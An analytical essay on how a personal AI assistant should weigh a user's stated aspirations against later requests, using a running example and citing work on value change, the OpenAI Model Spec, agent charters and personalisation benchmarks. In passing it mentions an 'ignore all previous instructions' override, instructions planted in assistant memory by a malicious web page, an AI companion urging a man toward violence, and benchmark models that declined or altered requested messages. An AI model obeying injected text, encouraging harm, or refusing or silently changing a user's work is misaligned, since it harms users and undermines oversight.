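Suppose Dana tells her assistant to forget the books. The assistant still has her original request, in her own words, and a record of the 30 evenings before it. It has to work out whether she is correcting a misunderstanding, changing her mind or having a bad evening. Other aspirations are doubtful from the start, because they would hurt the person or because they came from somebody else, perhaps the assistant itself.

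### The Anchoring Problem

Lang calls the difficulty of responding to someone like Dana the Anchoring Problem. An AI adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values a user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values she now professes. The first approach may keep urging a woman to read novels after she has outgrown the wish to, while the second will let her give up the plan whenever reading gets hard.

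The problem arises if a personalised adviser works as Lang expects, using what a user tells it and what her data show to build one model of the person she is and another of the person she wants to be. It then gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them. Lang imagines a lapsed vegetarian who asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host. The adviser reminds her of the vegetarian she hopes to become again, and she replies that she doesn't recognise herself in that description.

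In this design, the request and the behavioural record don't normally compete. Dana's record mostly describes where she is starting from, and her request describes where she wants to go. Once she disowns the request, however, the adviser no longer knows where it should be helping her to go. Lang gives three possible explanations for a disavowal:

- **A bad model.** The adviser misunderstood her. Dana wanted thrillers for the train, and the assistant has been offering her Victorian novels at bedtime.
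- **A real change.** The adviser understood her correctly, but she no longer wants to be a reader.
- **An excuse.** She still wants to be a reader but denies it, either because she is failing at it or because she doesn't know her own mind.

Lang thinks a user's wording can often show whether the model of what they wanted was wrong or they have really changed, because people say they "never" wanted something if the model was wrong and "no longer" want it if they have changed. But someone making an excuse could use either wording. In another of Lang's examples, a man who believes in utilitarianism hears that he should give his excess wealth to charity and decides that the theory is too demanding. He may have discovered what he really believes, or he may have slipped from "I find this hard" to "this asks too much". The conversation could sound almost the same either way.

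### Reasoning with the user

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user work out together what has changed. The adviser can point to patterns in the user's behaviour over time, while the user knows how things feel and what has happened in their life. Both have to give reasons, so an adviser that doubts the user's account must be able to explain why.

They presume that if Dana held a value last week, she probably still holds it unless something has happened. An abrupt, large change with no obvious cause needs more explanation than a small one with a clear cause. Dana would have to prove only that her aims have really changed, not that videos are better than novels.

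The adviser also looks for emotional signs. If she feels she has let herself down, she probably still holds the old value, but if the old goal feels like somebody else's, she has probably dropped it. Lang admits these signs can mislead, as they would with Huck Finn, who felt guilty about helping Jim. If the discussion doesn't settle the question, the adviser leaves its models unchanged and waits for more evidence.

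### Must Dana explain herself?

Lang says that such an adviser doesn't veto or coerce, and holds the user to account only by "refusing revision or realignment without dialectical support". That may be mild if the adviser can only talk, but Dana's assistant also arranges what she sees on her tablet. If it keeps opening the novel until she justifies herself well enough, she has to win an argument before she can spend the evening as she likes.

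The burden is also heavier for some people than others. Arpaly's chemistry student left her degree for good reasons that she never put into words, so she would have done badly in a discussion like this. Lang accepts that people sometimes can't say why they feel different, and leaves users with little self-insight or little capacity for long discussions to future work. Waiting for better evidence doesn't protect them, because the adviser keeps following its old model in the meantime.

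The burden of proof is more defensible as a rule about what the assistant should believe. A sudden, unexplained change is more likely to reverse, so the assistant has reason to doubt that it will last. That doesn't mean Dana owes anyone an explanation. When she tells the assistant to stop offering books, it should stop at once, though it can keep an open mind about whether she will want them again. Her rule about wine is different because she asked the assistant in advance to resist her.

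Another objection is that the assistant's picture of Dana could become self-fulfilling. People often trust machines more than they should, so if the assistant tells her that she is really a reader having a lapse, she may believe it and act accordingly. Even the wording of a question can influence her. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people liked a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the probabilities were identical. Dana might likewise answer "Are you giving up on reading?" differently from "Would you like your evenings back?"

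Lang replies that advice with no influence would be useless, and that people already live with pressure from advertisers, political campaigns, friends and family. Users could choose how forcefully their adviser may influence them, and without clear instructions it should stick to factual claims in neutral language. That default is sensible, but the comparison with advertisers is less convincing. An advertiser may change what Dana wants, but Lang's adviser would also judge whether the change was genuine.

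Dana's approval would not show that the assistant had understood her, because she might be pleased with one that confidently told her who she was, whether or not it was right. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases of each type. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what users did next.

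### Harmful and imposed aspirations

Lang briefly considers someone who wants to lose 20 pounds, but not in a single month by whatever means that takes. On this view, a properly specified aspiration includes how the person wants to achieve it. So if a user asks for a crash diet, the assistant can often serve her goal better by suggesting a slower method.

That won't work if the goal itself is dangerous. Suppose the user is already underweight and wants to lose another 20 pounds. She may have wanted this for years and be able to defend it fluently, so she could meet Lang's standards for a genuine aspiration. Her record shows that she still eats dinner most evenings. She wants to overcome that habit, but it is keeping her alive. The assistant should refuse to help her lose weight, tell her why and encourage her to see a doctor.

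Lang uses the example of an aspiring eugenicist to discuss harmful values. Lang suggests that society could accept some misuse because the technology is useful, or that developers could exclude values far outside mainstream moral opinion, much as commercial chatbots already refuse some requests. Lang finds a third reply more compelling, that co-reasoning makes people examine themselves and that people who do so tend to give up bad values.

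A real case shows how much that reply depends on the adviser. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recounts how Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, went to the Queen's residence in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill her, after an AI companion called Sarai had urged him on. Sarai was nothing like Lang's co-reasoner, so the case doesn't refute the proposal. But a developer can't be sure that every conversation will be as searching as Lang hopes, so the limits on what an assistant will help with should not depend on the quality of the conversation. Likely harm is a better basis for those limits than how unusual the user's values are, because even a very common wish, such as the wish to be thinner, can be harmful.

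Imposed aspirations are harder to recognise. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want, including in work, care and obedience. Suppose a user asks for help to become "less difficult" at home, and her record shows that she keeps applying for evening courses her husband dislikes. If the assistant treated the applications as lapses, it would help suppress what may be her own ambition.

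But the assistant can't dismiss a wish just because somebody else inspired it. Dana may want to read because her sister loves novels, and a woman may sincerely want a traditional marriage. The assistant should consider what would happen if the user dropped the goal. If Dana gave up reading, her sister might be a little disappointed. If the woman would face anger or lose access to money for dropping hers, the assistant should be much more cautious. It could ask her about this privately, and should not send progress reports to her husband.

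### Aspirations that come from the AI

An assistant can also introduce an aspiration that the user didn't have. If Dana had only asked for something better to do with her evenings, the assistant might have suggested long books because reading is commonly associated with self-improvement, even though she might have preferred to join a choir.

Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, examine how shared images, ideas and stories make some futures easier to imagine than others. They borrow the term "affordance" from psychology, where it means an action that an environment makes possible for a particular person. Stairs, for example, give most people a way up, but not someone in a wheelchair. Similarly, a story about a career may inspire one student and mean nothing to another, so nobody can predict an AI system's influence from its outputs alone.

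Fazelpour and Magnani give three reasons to examine AI's influence especially closely. Its suggestions are personalised and persuasive, and people often receive them in private, where nobody else can question them. AI also affects the films, advertisements and other media from which people get their ideals. Finally, a few companies control most of the systems. This concentration weakens another of Lang's replies, that many personal advisers are safer than one central one, because advisers built on the same model could all suggest the same few ways of living.

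Fazelpour and Magnani call it an aspirational harm when AI narrows or distorts people's ability to imagine what they could become. In one example, a careers system tries to interest girls in science by showing them successful women, but all the women are resilient and thrive in male-dominated workplaces. A girl who isn't like them may conclude that science is not for her. In an informal test, they also asked an image generator for images of Iranian schoolgirls in 2040. It added drones and holographic tablets but kept the hijabs, although Iranian schoolgirls had been protesting against the compulsory hijab.

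People may also do less about goals that an AI has written for them. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, asked 470 American adults to write about their past year. Some then wrote three goals of their own, while others received three that an AI model had drafted from their reflections. The AI's goals were more specific and measurable, but the people who received them agreed less that their goals reflected what they truly wanted. Their average agreement was 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 among people who wrote their own.

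Two weeks later, 73% of those who had written their own goals reported acting on at least two of them, compared with 47% of those with AI-written goals. The AI's goals also reduced the sense of ownership more among people with little confidence in their abilities, whom Chi and colleagues expect to be the most likely to ask for help. Participants couldn't revise the AI's drafts, so the difference may be larger than it would be in ordinary use.

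An assistant should therefore let Dana write her own goal before suggesting improvements, and record who proposed the goal. If she quickly abandons one that the assistant wrote, the most likely explanation is that she never really wanted it, and the assistant has little reason to suspect she is making an excuse.

### Can help with a goal make people less committed?

Even when people choose their own goals, a chatbot's help may leave them less committed. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 543 people in the UK to one of five chatbots. The control version sent two standard messages about setting goals and making if-then plans, and participants typed in their answers. The most elaborate version guided them step by step, offered personalised examples and asked follow-up questions until their answers were specific.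 The table gives average scores for these two groups.

| | Control | Most elaborate chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity of the goal (0–4) | 2.15 | 3.62 |
| Quality of the if-then plan (0–4) | 0.85 | 3.24 |
| Commitment to the goal (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.96 |

The control group also reported a stronger intention to act. The paper's main text describes the overall difference in commitment as statistically non-significant, but an appendix reports a clear difference of 0.24 points. The averages in the table fit the appendix better.

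Schimpf and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. Making a goal specific may have shown people how much effort it would take. In that case, their lower commitment could be more realistic and might protect them from persisting with a goal that doesn't suit them. Alternatively, the elaborate chatbot may have taken over too much of the process, so people felt the goal was less their own.

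These explanations would call for different responses if Dana lost interest after planning her reading in detail. If she had become more realistic, the assistant should accept her decision. If the assistant had taken over her project, it should step back and see whether her interest returned. The study gives a little evidence against the idea that people became more realistic. People who had just discovered how demanding their goals were would probably have rated them as harder or less attainable. But participants who used the elaborate chatbot rated their goals as slightly easier, if anything, and the groups did not differ clearly on attainability. Neither measure shows how much effort people were willing to make, though, and the study ended before anyone had time to act on their goals.

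In another experiment, reported in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026), employed adults set career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire or with no support. After two weeks, the coach group reported more progress than the group with no support (3.45 compared with 3.02 on a seven-point scale). The questionnaire group scored 3.34, which wasn't clearly different from the coach group's score. Commitment didn't differ clearly between the groups.

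The coach's main advantage over the questionnaire was that it made people feel more accountable. It did not bring their goals closer to their interests and values. Feeling accountable can help someone through a difficult week, but it could also keep Dana reading for the assistant's sake after she had stopped caring about books. An assistant that asks about her progress should therefore also ask occasionally whether she still wants the goal.

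### When one goal crowds out the others

Pursuing a goal can damage other things the user cares about, even when the goal is sincere, harmless and her own. *The self-unalignment problem*, a forum post about AI alignment, models a person as a set of parts with different wants, plus a process that turns those wants into actions. A request to an assistant comes out of that process and may not reflect what every part wants.

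In the post's example, someone asks an AI to help them be more productive at work. The AI could do this by making them care less about friends, family, sport and art, which would fulfil the request but sacrifice much else that they value.

An AI that tried to serve all the parts directly could make the opposite mistake. For example, someone might ask it to choose a holiday destination for them and their partner. If the AI calculated that the user would want to end the relationship after years of reflection, it might book somewhere horrible to start a fight. Asking people which of their desires should take priority may not solve the problem either because, the post argues, there could be many stable combinations of desires and desires about desires, with no obvious way to choose among them.

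The examples are deliberately extreme, and the post doesn't offer a complete solution. But Dana's request has a mild version of the same problem, because she didn't say what she would give up to make time for the books. She probably expected to watch fewer videos. If the reading replaced sleep or phone calls to her sister instead, she could meet her reading goal and be worse off.

The assistant can reduce this risk by asking at the start what she doesn't want to lose. It can also check her record. If her reading rises from 4 evenings a month to 15 while her calls to her sister fall from 8 to 2, the assistant should tell her. She might be happy with the trade, but she should know she is making it.

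### "Forget the books" on day 3 and day 90

Suppose Dana made her request on a Sunday. On Wednesday, day 3, she gets home late from work, and at a quarter past nine the assistant opens her novel. She tells it to forget the books. The assistant should close the novel and leave her alone for the evening, without reminding her of her request.

A real change of mind is possible but not very likely, since she has barely started. A lapse would be unsurprising at that hour. The assistant may also have misunderstood her, because after three days it knows little about what she meant by becoming a reader. Lang's adviser would probably question her about such an abrupt reversal, but her answers on Wednesday night may show little more than that she is tired.

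It would be better to ask her once, on Sunday morning, whether she wants to drop the plan, change it or carry on. If she wants to change it, the assistant has probably misunderstood something, and she can correct it. Some invented numbers show how useful her answer could be in deciding between a lapse and a change of mind. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she has really given up and an 80% chance that she was having a bad evening. Suppose also that she would choose to drop the plan on Sunday with a probability of 90% if she has given up, and 10% if she hasn't. The chance that she has given up is then:

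- if she drops the plan: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69%
- if she doesn't: 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72) = 3%

If she gives up the aspiration, the assistant should accept her answer, even though there is a 31% chance that she will regret it. She has now given that answer twice, at different times of day, and she can easily start again.

Now suppose Dana carries on until day 90 before telling the assistant to forget the books. By then she has read on 35 evenings and finished four novels. Lang notes that a value can lose its appeal once people know it better, and Dana now knows much more about reading long books than she did when she made the request. Holding her to that request would mean favouring a choice she made when she knew less. The assistant should end the plan, and might ask whether she wants to keep any part of it, such as the early starts.

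If she has read on only 5 of the 90 evenings, and none in the past month, she has learned less about long books but has good evidence that the plan isn't working. The assistant could offer one alternative, such as audiobooks. If she declines, it should end the plan in this case too.

By day 90 the assistant may have caused some of the problem. The user may be tired of its progress reports rather than of novels, or she may miss talking to her sister. The assistant shouldn't try to diagnose which. It could offer to show her what she originally asked for, how often she has read, and what she has been doing less of, and let her draw her own conclusions.

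"Forget" might also mean that she wants the assistant to delete what it has stored. The assistant should check with her before deleting anything, because she might want her reading list later, but it should delete everything if that is what she meant. Otherwise it can keep the old request on file without acting on it. On day 3 it has good reason to raise the subject once more, but after day 90 it should wait for her to mention books again.

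## How could deference to aspirations be written as a rule?

For Dana's assistant to open her novels, refuse her wine and know when to give up on either, someone has to write down what it should do. AI companies already publish instructions for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave, including when instructions conflict.

### Would a commitment request survive?

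OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. From highest to lowest, the levels are root (fixed rules that nobody can override), system (OpenAI's other rules), developer (the companies that build products on its models), user, and guideline (defaults that a model may drop when the context suggests it should). Within a level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, adds that explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones. OpenAI has since revised the spec, but the update summaries in its *Model Release Notes* up to August 2026 mention no change to this order.

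Both of Dana's instructions about alcohol are explicit and come from the user, so the later one, "order wine", replaces the earlier one, "do not let me order alcohol, whatever I tell you later". OpenAI makes no exception for an instruction meant to override later ones, so her commitment request would fail the first Friday she changed her mind.

Dana's earlier instruction would probably serve only as a reminder. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who is quitting tomorrow asks for help with a resignation letter, but has previously said that saving for a home and having a stable income are top priorities. The preferred reply raises those goals and suggests alternatives before drafting anything. The assistant should still respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. On Friday, a model following these rules would probably mention the instruction, ask Dana whether she still wanted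 the wine, and order it if she did.

Even the reminder could stop, because OpenAI places this advice at the guideline level, where a user's history can implicitly override it. If Dana dismissed the reminder often enough, the model could reasonably infer that she didn't want it. Other defaults, such as truthfulness, have more protection. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can change them, because they shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". An aspirational request should arguably have the same protection. Dana's 26 evenings of videos could then change how the assistant helped her, but she would have to withdraw the request explicitly.

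A developer could make the commitment binding. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a maths tutor to give hints instead of solutions, and a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The tutor keeps giving hints, because the developer outranks the student. The developer of a shopping app could similarly instruct the model to enforce any rule that a user had recorded, and the model would then follow Dana's rule over her message on Friday. But the developer would control enforcement, and could also impose rules that Dana never asked for.

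OpenAI also requires an assistant that acts on someone's behalf to agree with them on a scope that sets which goals it may pursue, what it may spend and when it must check with them. It suggests recording the scope in fields such as permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost, with a timer after which the assistant must stop until the user confirms a new scope. If Dana's scope excluded alcohol, the assistant couldn't buy wine on its own initiative, even if it expected her to be pleased. But the scope wouldn't stop Dana from changing her mind on Friday night and approving a wider one. The format is still a good starting point for a commitment rule.

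### What does a good assistant owe its user?

OpenAI favours the latest instruction, which assumes that an assistant should usually do what the user wants now. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant can't take anyone's preferences as its ultimate target, because preferences change and conflict.

Some changes in preference are easy to handle because they correct a mistake. If Dana picks a novel because she wrongly thinks it is short, the assistant can aim for what she would want if she knew its length. But people's preferences also drift, adapt to addictive surroundings, or change because people cultivate new tastes on purpose, and the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones. An assistant that combined Dana's past, present and future wishes would have to decide how much weight to give each, and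 would treat her as a series of separate selves instead of one person.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead meet the standards of its role. They point out that developers already train models partly this way. The people who compare chatbot answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it, so their ratings are evidence about a standard that someone has already chosen.

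For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several norms without claiming to settle the matter:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another.
- When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is best.
- It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and leaves them free to change.
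- It takes other people's interests into account.

The first norm limits what the assistant can learn from Dana's shopping. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system can learn preferences quite well for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Dana's past orders may show which bread she likes, but they are a poor guide to whether she wants to keep drinking. The norm about values gives her earlier instruction more weight than OpenAI's rule does.

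These norms still don't settle whether the assistant should place Friday's order. Respect for Dana's autonomy favours placing it, while respect for her values may favour declining it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should negotiate the details. Dana and her assistant could negotiate some of them, since people can give the same helper different roles. A shop fills orders, but a friend who has agreed to look after someone's car keys may refuse to return them for a while. Dana's instruction gives the assistant the friend's role for one product. Like the friend, the assistant needs to know what to withhold, for how long, and how the owner can get it back. Dana hasn't given it that role for her videos, because asking for help with reading doesn't authorise it to keep anything from her.

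### A charter and a late-night override

Schrage's *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, a working paper from MIT, builds on Schelling's picture of a person as several selves with different aims. An agent that always obeys the latest instruction serves whichever self gave it. Schrage describes a chief financial officer who, after midnight and before an earnings call, approves nearly all of an AI agent's 17 queued recommendations in order to get to bed. The agent has obeyed its user, but the tired executive may not be judging by the priorities they set when rested.

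Schrage's remedy is an agent charter, a set of standing instructions on what an agent should do, what it should question and when it needs permission. For Schrage, the charter's authority comes from the conditions under which the person wrote it, not from a claim that the self who plans is the real one. The person had reflected and made an explicit commitment, at some distance in time from the temptation, and was willing to have the results judged later.

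Whether Dana's instruction about alcohol meets these conditions depends on when she wrote it. If she wrote it on a quiet Tuesday after thinking about it for a month, it does. If she wrote it with a hangover, it may not, because she was far from wanting a drink but perhaps full of remorse, which also passes. The assistant could ask her to confirm such a rule two days later. A cancellation can meet the same conditions. If Dana thinks it over and drops the rule on a Sunday morning, her decision has as much authority as the rule did. Schrage's sample charter for the executive forbids the agent to treat the latest instruction as automatically superior, which is the reverse of OpenAI's default, but it allows for such cancellations by authorising the executive to learn, reconsider and reverse earlier decisions.

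In Schrage's main example of an override, an executive has told an agent to flag any vendor renewal over 5% before accepting it. At 11pm, the executive tells it to push one through. The agent logs that the renewal exceeds the threshold and that the executive has requested an override, then brings the conflict to the executive's attention without complying or refusing. Under the sample charter, an agent facing a material decision should ask whether an assumption, the criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off has changed, rather than merely ask for confirmation. If nothing has changed, it should make that visible.

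This suits a contract that can wait until morning, but with wine on a Friday night the assistant has to either comply or refuse. Even if it logs the conflict, placing the order is complying and waiting is refusing for the evening. A rule for Dana therefore has to specify what the assistant should do while the conflict is unresolved.

Asking what has changed also suits the executive better, because Dana doesn't have to justify a glass of wine to anyone. Schrage proposes the charter but reports no trial of one, so it is still unclear whether writing one improves anyone's decisions.

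### A model rule for Dana

The rule below is an untested illustration. It combines the recorded fields that OpenAI suggests with Schrage's idea of a charter, and treats Dana's two requests separately.

| Field | Reading | Alcohol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim, in her words | "Make me a reader of long books" | "Do not let me order alcohol, whatever I tell you later" |
| Scope | What her tablet opens on free evenings | Orders through the assistant, except for guests or cooking if she asks by noon the day before |
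| Strength | Remind | Refuse |
| Permitted uses of the record | Choosing times and books, but not deciding that she has given up | Counting past orders for the review, but not guessing her state of mind |
| Expiry | After 90 days, unless she renews it | After 28 days, unless she renews it |
| Review date | The first Sunday, then monthly | The last Sunday before it expires |
| Exit route | Tell the assistant at any time, with immediate effect | Cancel on any morning, with effect from the next day |
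| Hard limits | Never lock or delete her videos | Never block her bank card or cancel orders she places herself |

For both requests, the assistant also never reports on Dana to anyone else, and danger to health overrides everything in the table.

The strength field has three settings. "Remind" means the assistant mentions or displays the aim once, then does as Dana asks. "Delay" means it waits for an agreed time, then goes ahead if she still wants it to. "Refuse" means it won't do the thing while the rule is in force. Dana chooses the setting, and the assistant shouldn't suggest "refuse" unprompted, since people accept many commitments they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

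The exception for guests depends on when Dana asks rather than why, so the assistant doesn't have to decide at nine on a Friday whether she really has guests.

When a message from Dana conflicts with the rule, the assistant goes through these checks in order:

1. If somebody may be in danger, it deals with that and suspends the rule.
2. If she has told it to stop, it stops everything it is doing.
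3. If the rule has expired or doesn't cover the request, it does as she asks.
4. If she has used the exit route, it ends the rule at the agreed time.
5. Otherwise it reminds, delays or refuses, as she chose.

This rule differs very little from OpenAI's order of instructions. Dana's later instruction still replaces her earlier one unless she set up in advance a way to cancel the earlier one and hasn't used it.

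### The rule in four cases

Suppose the assistant opens the novel on ten evenings, and Dana switches to videos each time without comment. The assistant keeps the same goal but tries another approach, perhaps opening the book before eight or suggesting a shorter one. At the next review, it asks whether she wants to continue. Her silence doesn't end the rule early, but if she doesn't answer, the rule expires on day 90. The alcohol rule requires no output when she is silent, and a cheerful message about another Friday without wine might only make her think of wine.

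Suppose Dana seems to have a lapse at nine on Friday and tells the assistant to order a bottle of wine. It replies, "I'm not ordering wine tonight because of the rule you made two weeks ago. You can cancel it tomorrow morning." It doesn't ask for her reasons, and it repeats this answer if she argues. It doesn't tell her she is having a lapse, because it can't be sure. If she has changed her mind, she can cancel the rule on Saturday morning and order again from Sunday, so the mistake keeps her from ordering through the assistant for two evenings. The reading rule is much gentler, and the assistant closes the novel if she says "not tonight."

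**A considered change.** On Tuesday morning, Dana writes that she has thought about the rule and would like wine at weekends. The assistant confirms that the rule will end at midnight and offers once to replace it with a narrower one. Schrage's question about what has changed could be optional here. Dana might cancel on a Tuesday morning without having thought about it, but the assistant can't observe her reasoning, so the rule depends only on how she cancels.

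**A danger to health.** Dana says she had been drinking heavily every day, stopped yesterday, and is now sweating and shaking. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures in people who are dependent on alcohol, so her goal may be putting her at risk. The assistant tells her that these could be withdrawal symptoms and that she needs medical help now, and it offers to call for help. It suspends the rule and doesn't congratulate her on stopping.

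Other aspirations are dangerous from the outset. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who hates being fat asks how to starve without others noticing. In the preferred reply, the assistant is sympathetic, declines to help with starvation and offers other ways to reach the user's goal. Nobody should be able to turn off this kind of response through the form, for instance by recording a rule that the assistant must ignore signs of illness.

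### Questions, stale rules and profits

Filling in eight fields is a lot of work for someone who only wanted to read more. OpenAI warns that if an assistant asks people to confirm trivial actions, they may get used to confirming everything. Schrage takes seriously the broader objection that constantly deliberating about which self should act could crowd out the unselfconscious activity that gives life much of its value. Most people may also want to buy agents that simply do things. Schrage responds by reserving charters for consequential decisions. Similarly, for the reading rule, Dana's assistant could ask her only for the aim and a convenient time and use defaults for the other fields. It could go through the whole form only when she asks it to refuse something.

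Rules can also become out of date. Schrage warns that an agent aligned with a snapshot of someone's wishes can stop her from becoming anyone she had not already committed to being. An expiry date limits this problem, but a shorter term means asking her more often whether to renew. Suppose Dana loses interest at a random point during a rule's life and doesn't mention it. On average, a 28-day rule will outlast her interest by 14 days and a 90-day rule by 45. If she keeps renewing them, she will have to do so about 13 times a year for the shorter rule and about 4 times for the longer one. It makes sense to give the stricter rule the shorter term, because an outdated refusal is more of a nuisance than an unwanted novel on her screen.

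The provider's interests are harder to manage. A company that earns commission on groceries loses money when its assistant refuses to order wine. One that profits from attention might gain from frequent chats about Dana's reading, even if she never finished a book. Schrage argues that an agent without a charter will pursue whatever the platform optimises for, but the platform may also design the form Dana uses to write her charter. It could make "remind" the default for rules that reduce its income and "refuse" the default for rules that hurt a competitor.

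OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue or upselling as goals of their own. For example, if a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the assistant should explain that the free plan may be enough. The document's list of forbidden goals isn't exhaustive and doesn't include time spent on the product, but in 2026 OpenAI described this part of the document as including a commitment not to optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site".

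That leaves the company to judge which hours are beneficial. Dana could settle part of this by asking to rely on her assistant less, since an extra hour with it would then presumably not be beneficial. OpenAI also notes that the document describes only the model, while the full product includes features such as memory. A stream of notifications could therefore draw Dana back even if the model followed every rule. A provider that took her request seriously would apply it to notifications too and, when suggesting a change to her rule, would tell her if it stood to gain.

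Competition may not solve the problem. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. But Dana would be most likely to switch to a more lenient assistant on a Friday night, when she wants what she asked the first one to refuse. Some people value strict tools enough to give up money to keep them, so there may be a market for assistants that keep refusing, though customers would have to choose one before they were tempted.

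### Why Dana must be able to stop the assistant

Under the model rule, Dana can say "stop" at any moment, including on Friday night, and the assistant will end whatever it is doing. This doesn't defeat the commitment she made expecting to resist it later, because the assistant orders no wine while it is stopped. When she starts it again, the rule is still in force unless it has expired or she has cancelled it.

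This works only because the assistant enforces her rule by doing nothing. If it had locked her shopping apps or taken control of her bank card, stopping the assistant might leave her locked out. So it should never hold anything she can't get back without its help.

Dana needs the power to stop the assistant because the rule, or the assistant's understanding of it, may be wrong. The assistant may have misread what she wanted. Her husband may have typed the instruction on her tablet, or a malicious web page may have planted it in the assistant's memory. If the assistant then decided for itself whether she could stop it, it would be relying on the same faulty judgement. OpenAI similarly forbids its models to evade shutdown or pursue self-preservation, and puts these prohibitions at the root level, where no user can remove them. If a commitment request could create an exception, a single false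 memory of such a request would be enough for the assistant to keep acting after Dana told it to stop.

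## How could anyone check that an assistant follows the rule?

Dana's assistant could tell her that it has recorded her rule about alcohol but then order wine on Friday. It could also follow that rule but drop her reading plan after she spends a few evenings watching videos. Developers can look for such failures by testing the assistant with invented users before release or by checking its logs afterwards. They can also ask Dana after three months whether the assistant helped.

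### What existing benchmarks reward

Several benchmarks test how well language models use what they know about a person, and in many of them the right answer is whatever fits that person's past. *UserToolBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a user's earlier interactions and an incomplete instruction, such as a hotel request with no budget. The best model matched the reference answer 49% of the time. It scored 70% on a looser measure that accepted any sensible way of completing the task, so it often did something reasonable that was wrong for that user.

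The reference answers come from profiles of the users' stable preferences. If Dana's profile listed evening videos, an assistant that queued videos would be marked correct. Yin and colleagues leave reversals of preference and conflicts between goals to future work. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, similarly uses a dominant pattern in someone's past activity to fill in details that their instruction leaves out. This makes sense for hotel budgets, but it would work against anyone trying to change.

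*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer what a user wants when that depends on the setting. One invented user prefers classical proofs when working with one colleague and computational methods with another. Ten models read eight earlier chats and had to infer which preference applied to a new request. Less than half of what any model inferred was correct, and none found more than 65% of what the user wanted. Newer models would probably do better.

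In a third of the 756 cases, the user had reversed an earlier preference. Most models did best on these, apparently because they gave more weight to the latest chats. That tendency would work against Dana's request, as would a memory system that favours recent entries.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can distinguish a person's values from superficial features of their choices. Suppose someone always picks doctors who explain the options carefully, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant might learn that she wants careful explanations or that she wants family doctors. The benchmark shows a model up to 40 choices in which a value and a surface feature always occur together, then separates them and has the model predict which option the user would pick. Nine models chose the option with the value only 30% of the time, compared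 with 50% for guessing. Telling them to go by the value raised this to 33%.

Ashkinaze and colleagues connect values with Frankfurt's second-order desires, but the models they test have to infer those values from people's choices, so the test couldn't distinguish his unwilling addict from his willing one. The low scores still suggest that Dana's record could mislead an assistant. If her first four books were all thrillers from her sister's shelf, an assistant might learn to offer thrillers when she really liked having something to discuss with her sister.

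The October 2026 benchmark *Beyond Preference Following* includes cases where a stored preference conflicts with the current request. It pairs each of 64 rewriting tasks with four preferences: one that fits the task, one that competes with a softer aim of the task, one that breaks a firm requirement, and one that is irrelevant. It also runs each task without stored preferences as a baseline.

When a preference conflicted with a requirement of the request, the three models still met the requirement in 91% of 576 responses. In 21 responses, 19 of them from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they followed the preference and failed the task. These tasks had all gone well without a profile, which suggests that the stored preference contributed to the failures.

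In the softer conflicts, Gemini-3.5-Flash met the request's requirements and followed the preference more often than the other two models, in 77% of cases. But in cases where all three models did both, its answers lost the most quality compared with answers written without a profile. For example, a notice about a room change can contain every required fact but be less useful because it gives the reason for the move before the new room number. An assistant that offers Dana a chapter and then videos could fail in the same way, by satisfying both signals without helping her much.

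### When a new request contradicts the history

All the stored preferences in that benchmark are about writing style. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tests a case closer to Dana's, in which a person changes direction after a long conversation. Six models each spent ten rounds advising a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. Depending on the conversation, the executive stood by the decision, wavered, or came to regret it. He then asked for a message that went against the conversation, such as an offer to bring Alex back.

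In a second scenario, a founder worked through plans to list a company on the stock market, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. The table shows how often each model did as asked.

| Model | Wrote the message about Alex (of 45) | Of these, made unrequested changes | Wrote the board email as asked (of 15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
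| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 9 | 0 |

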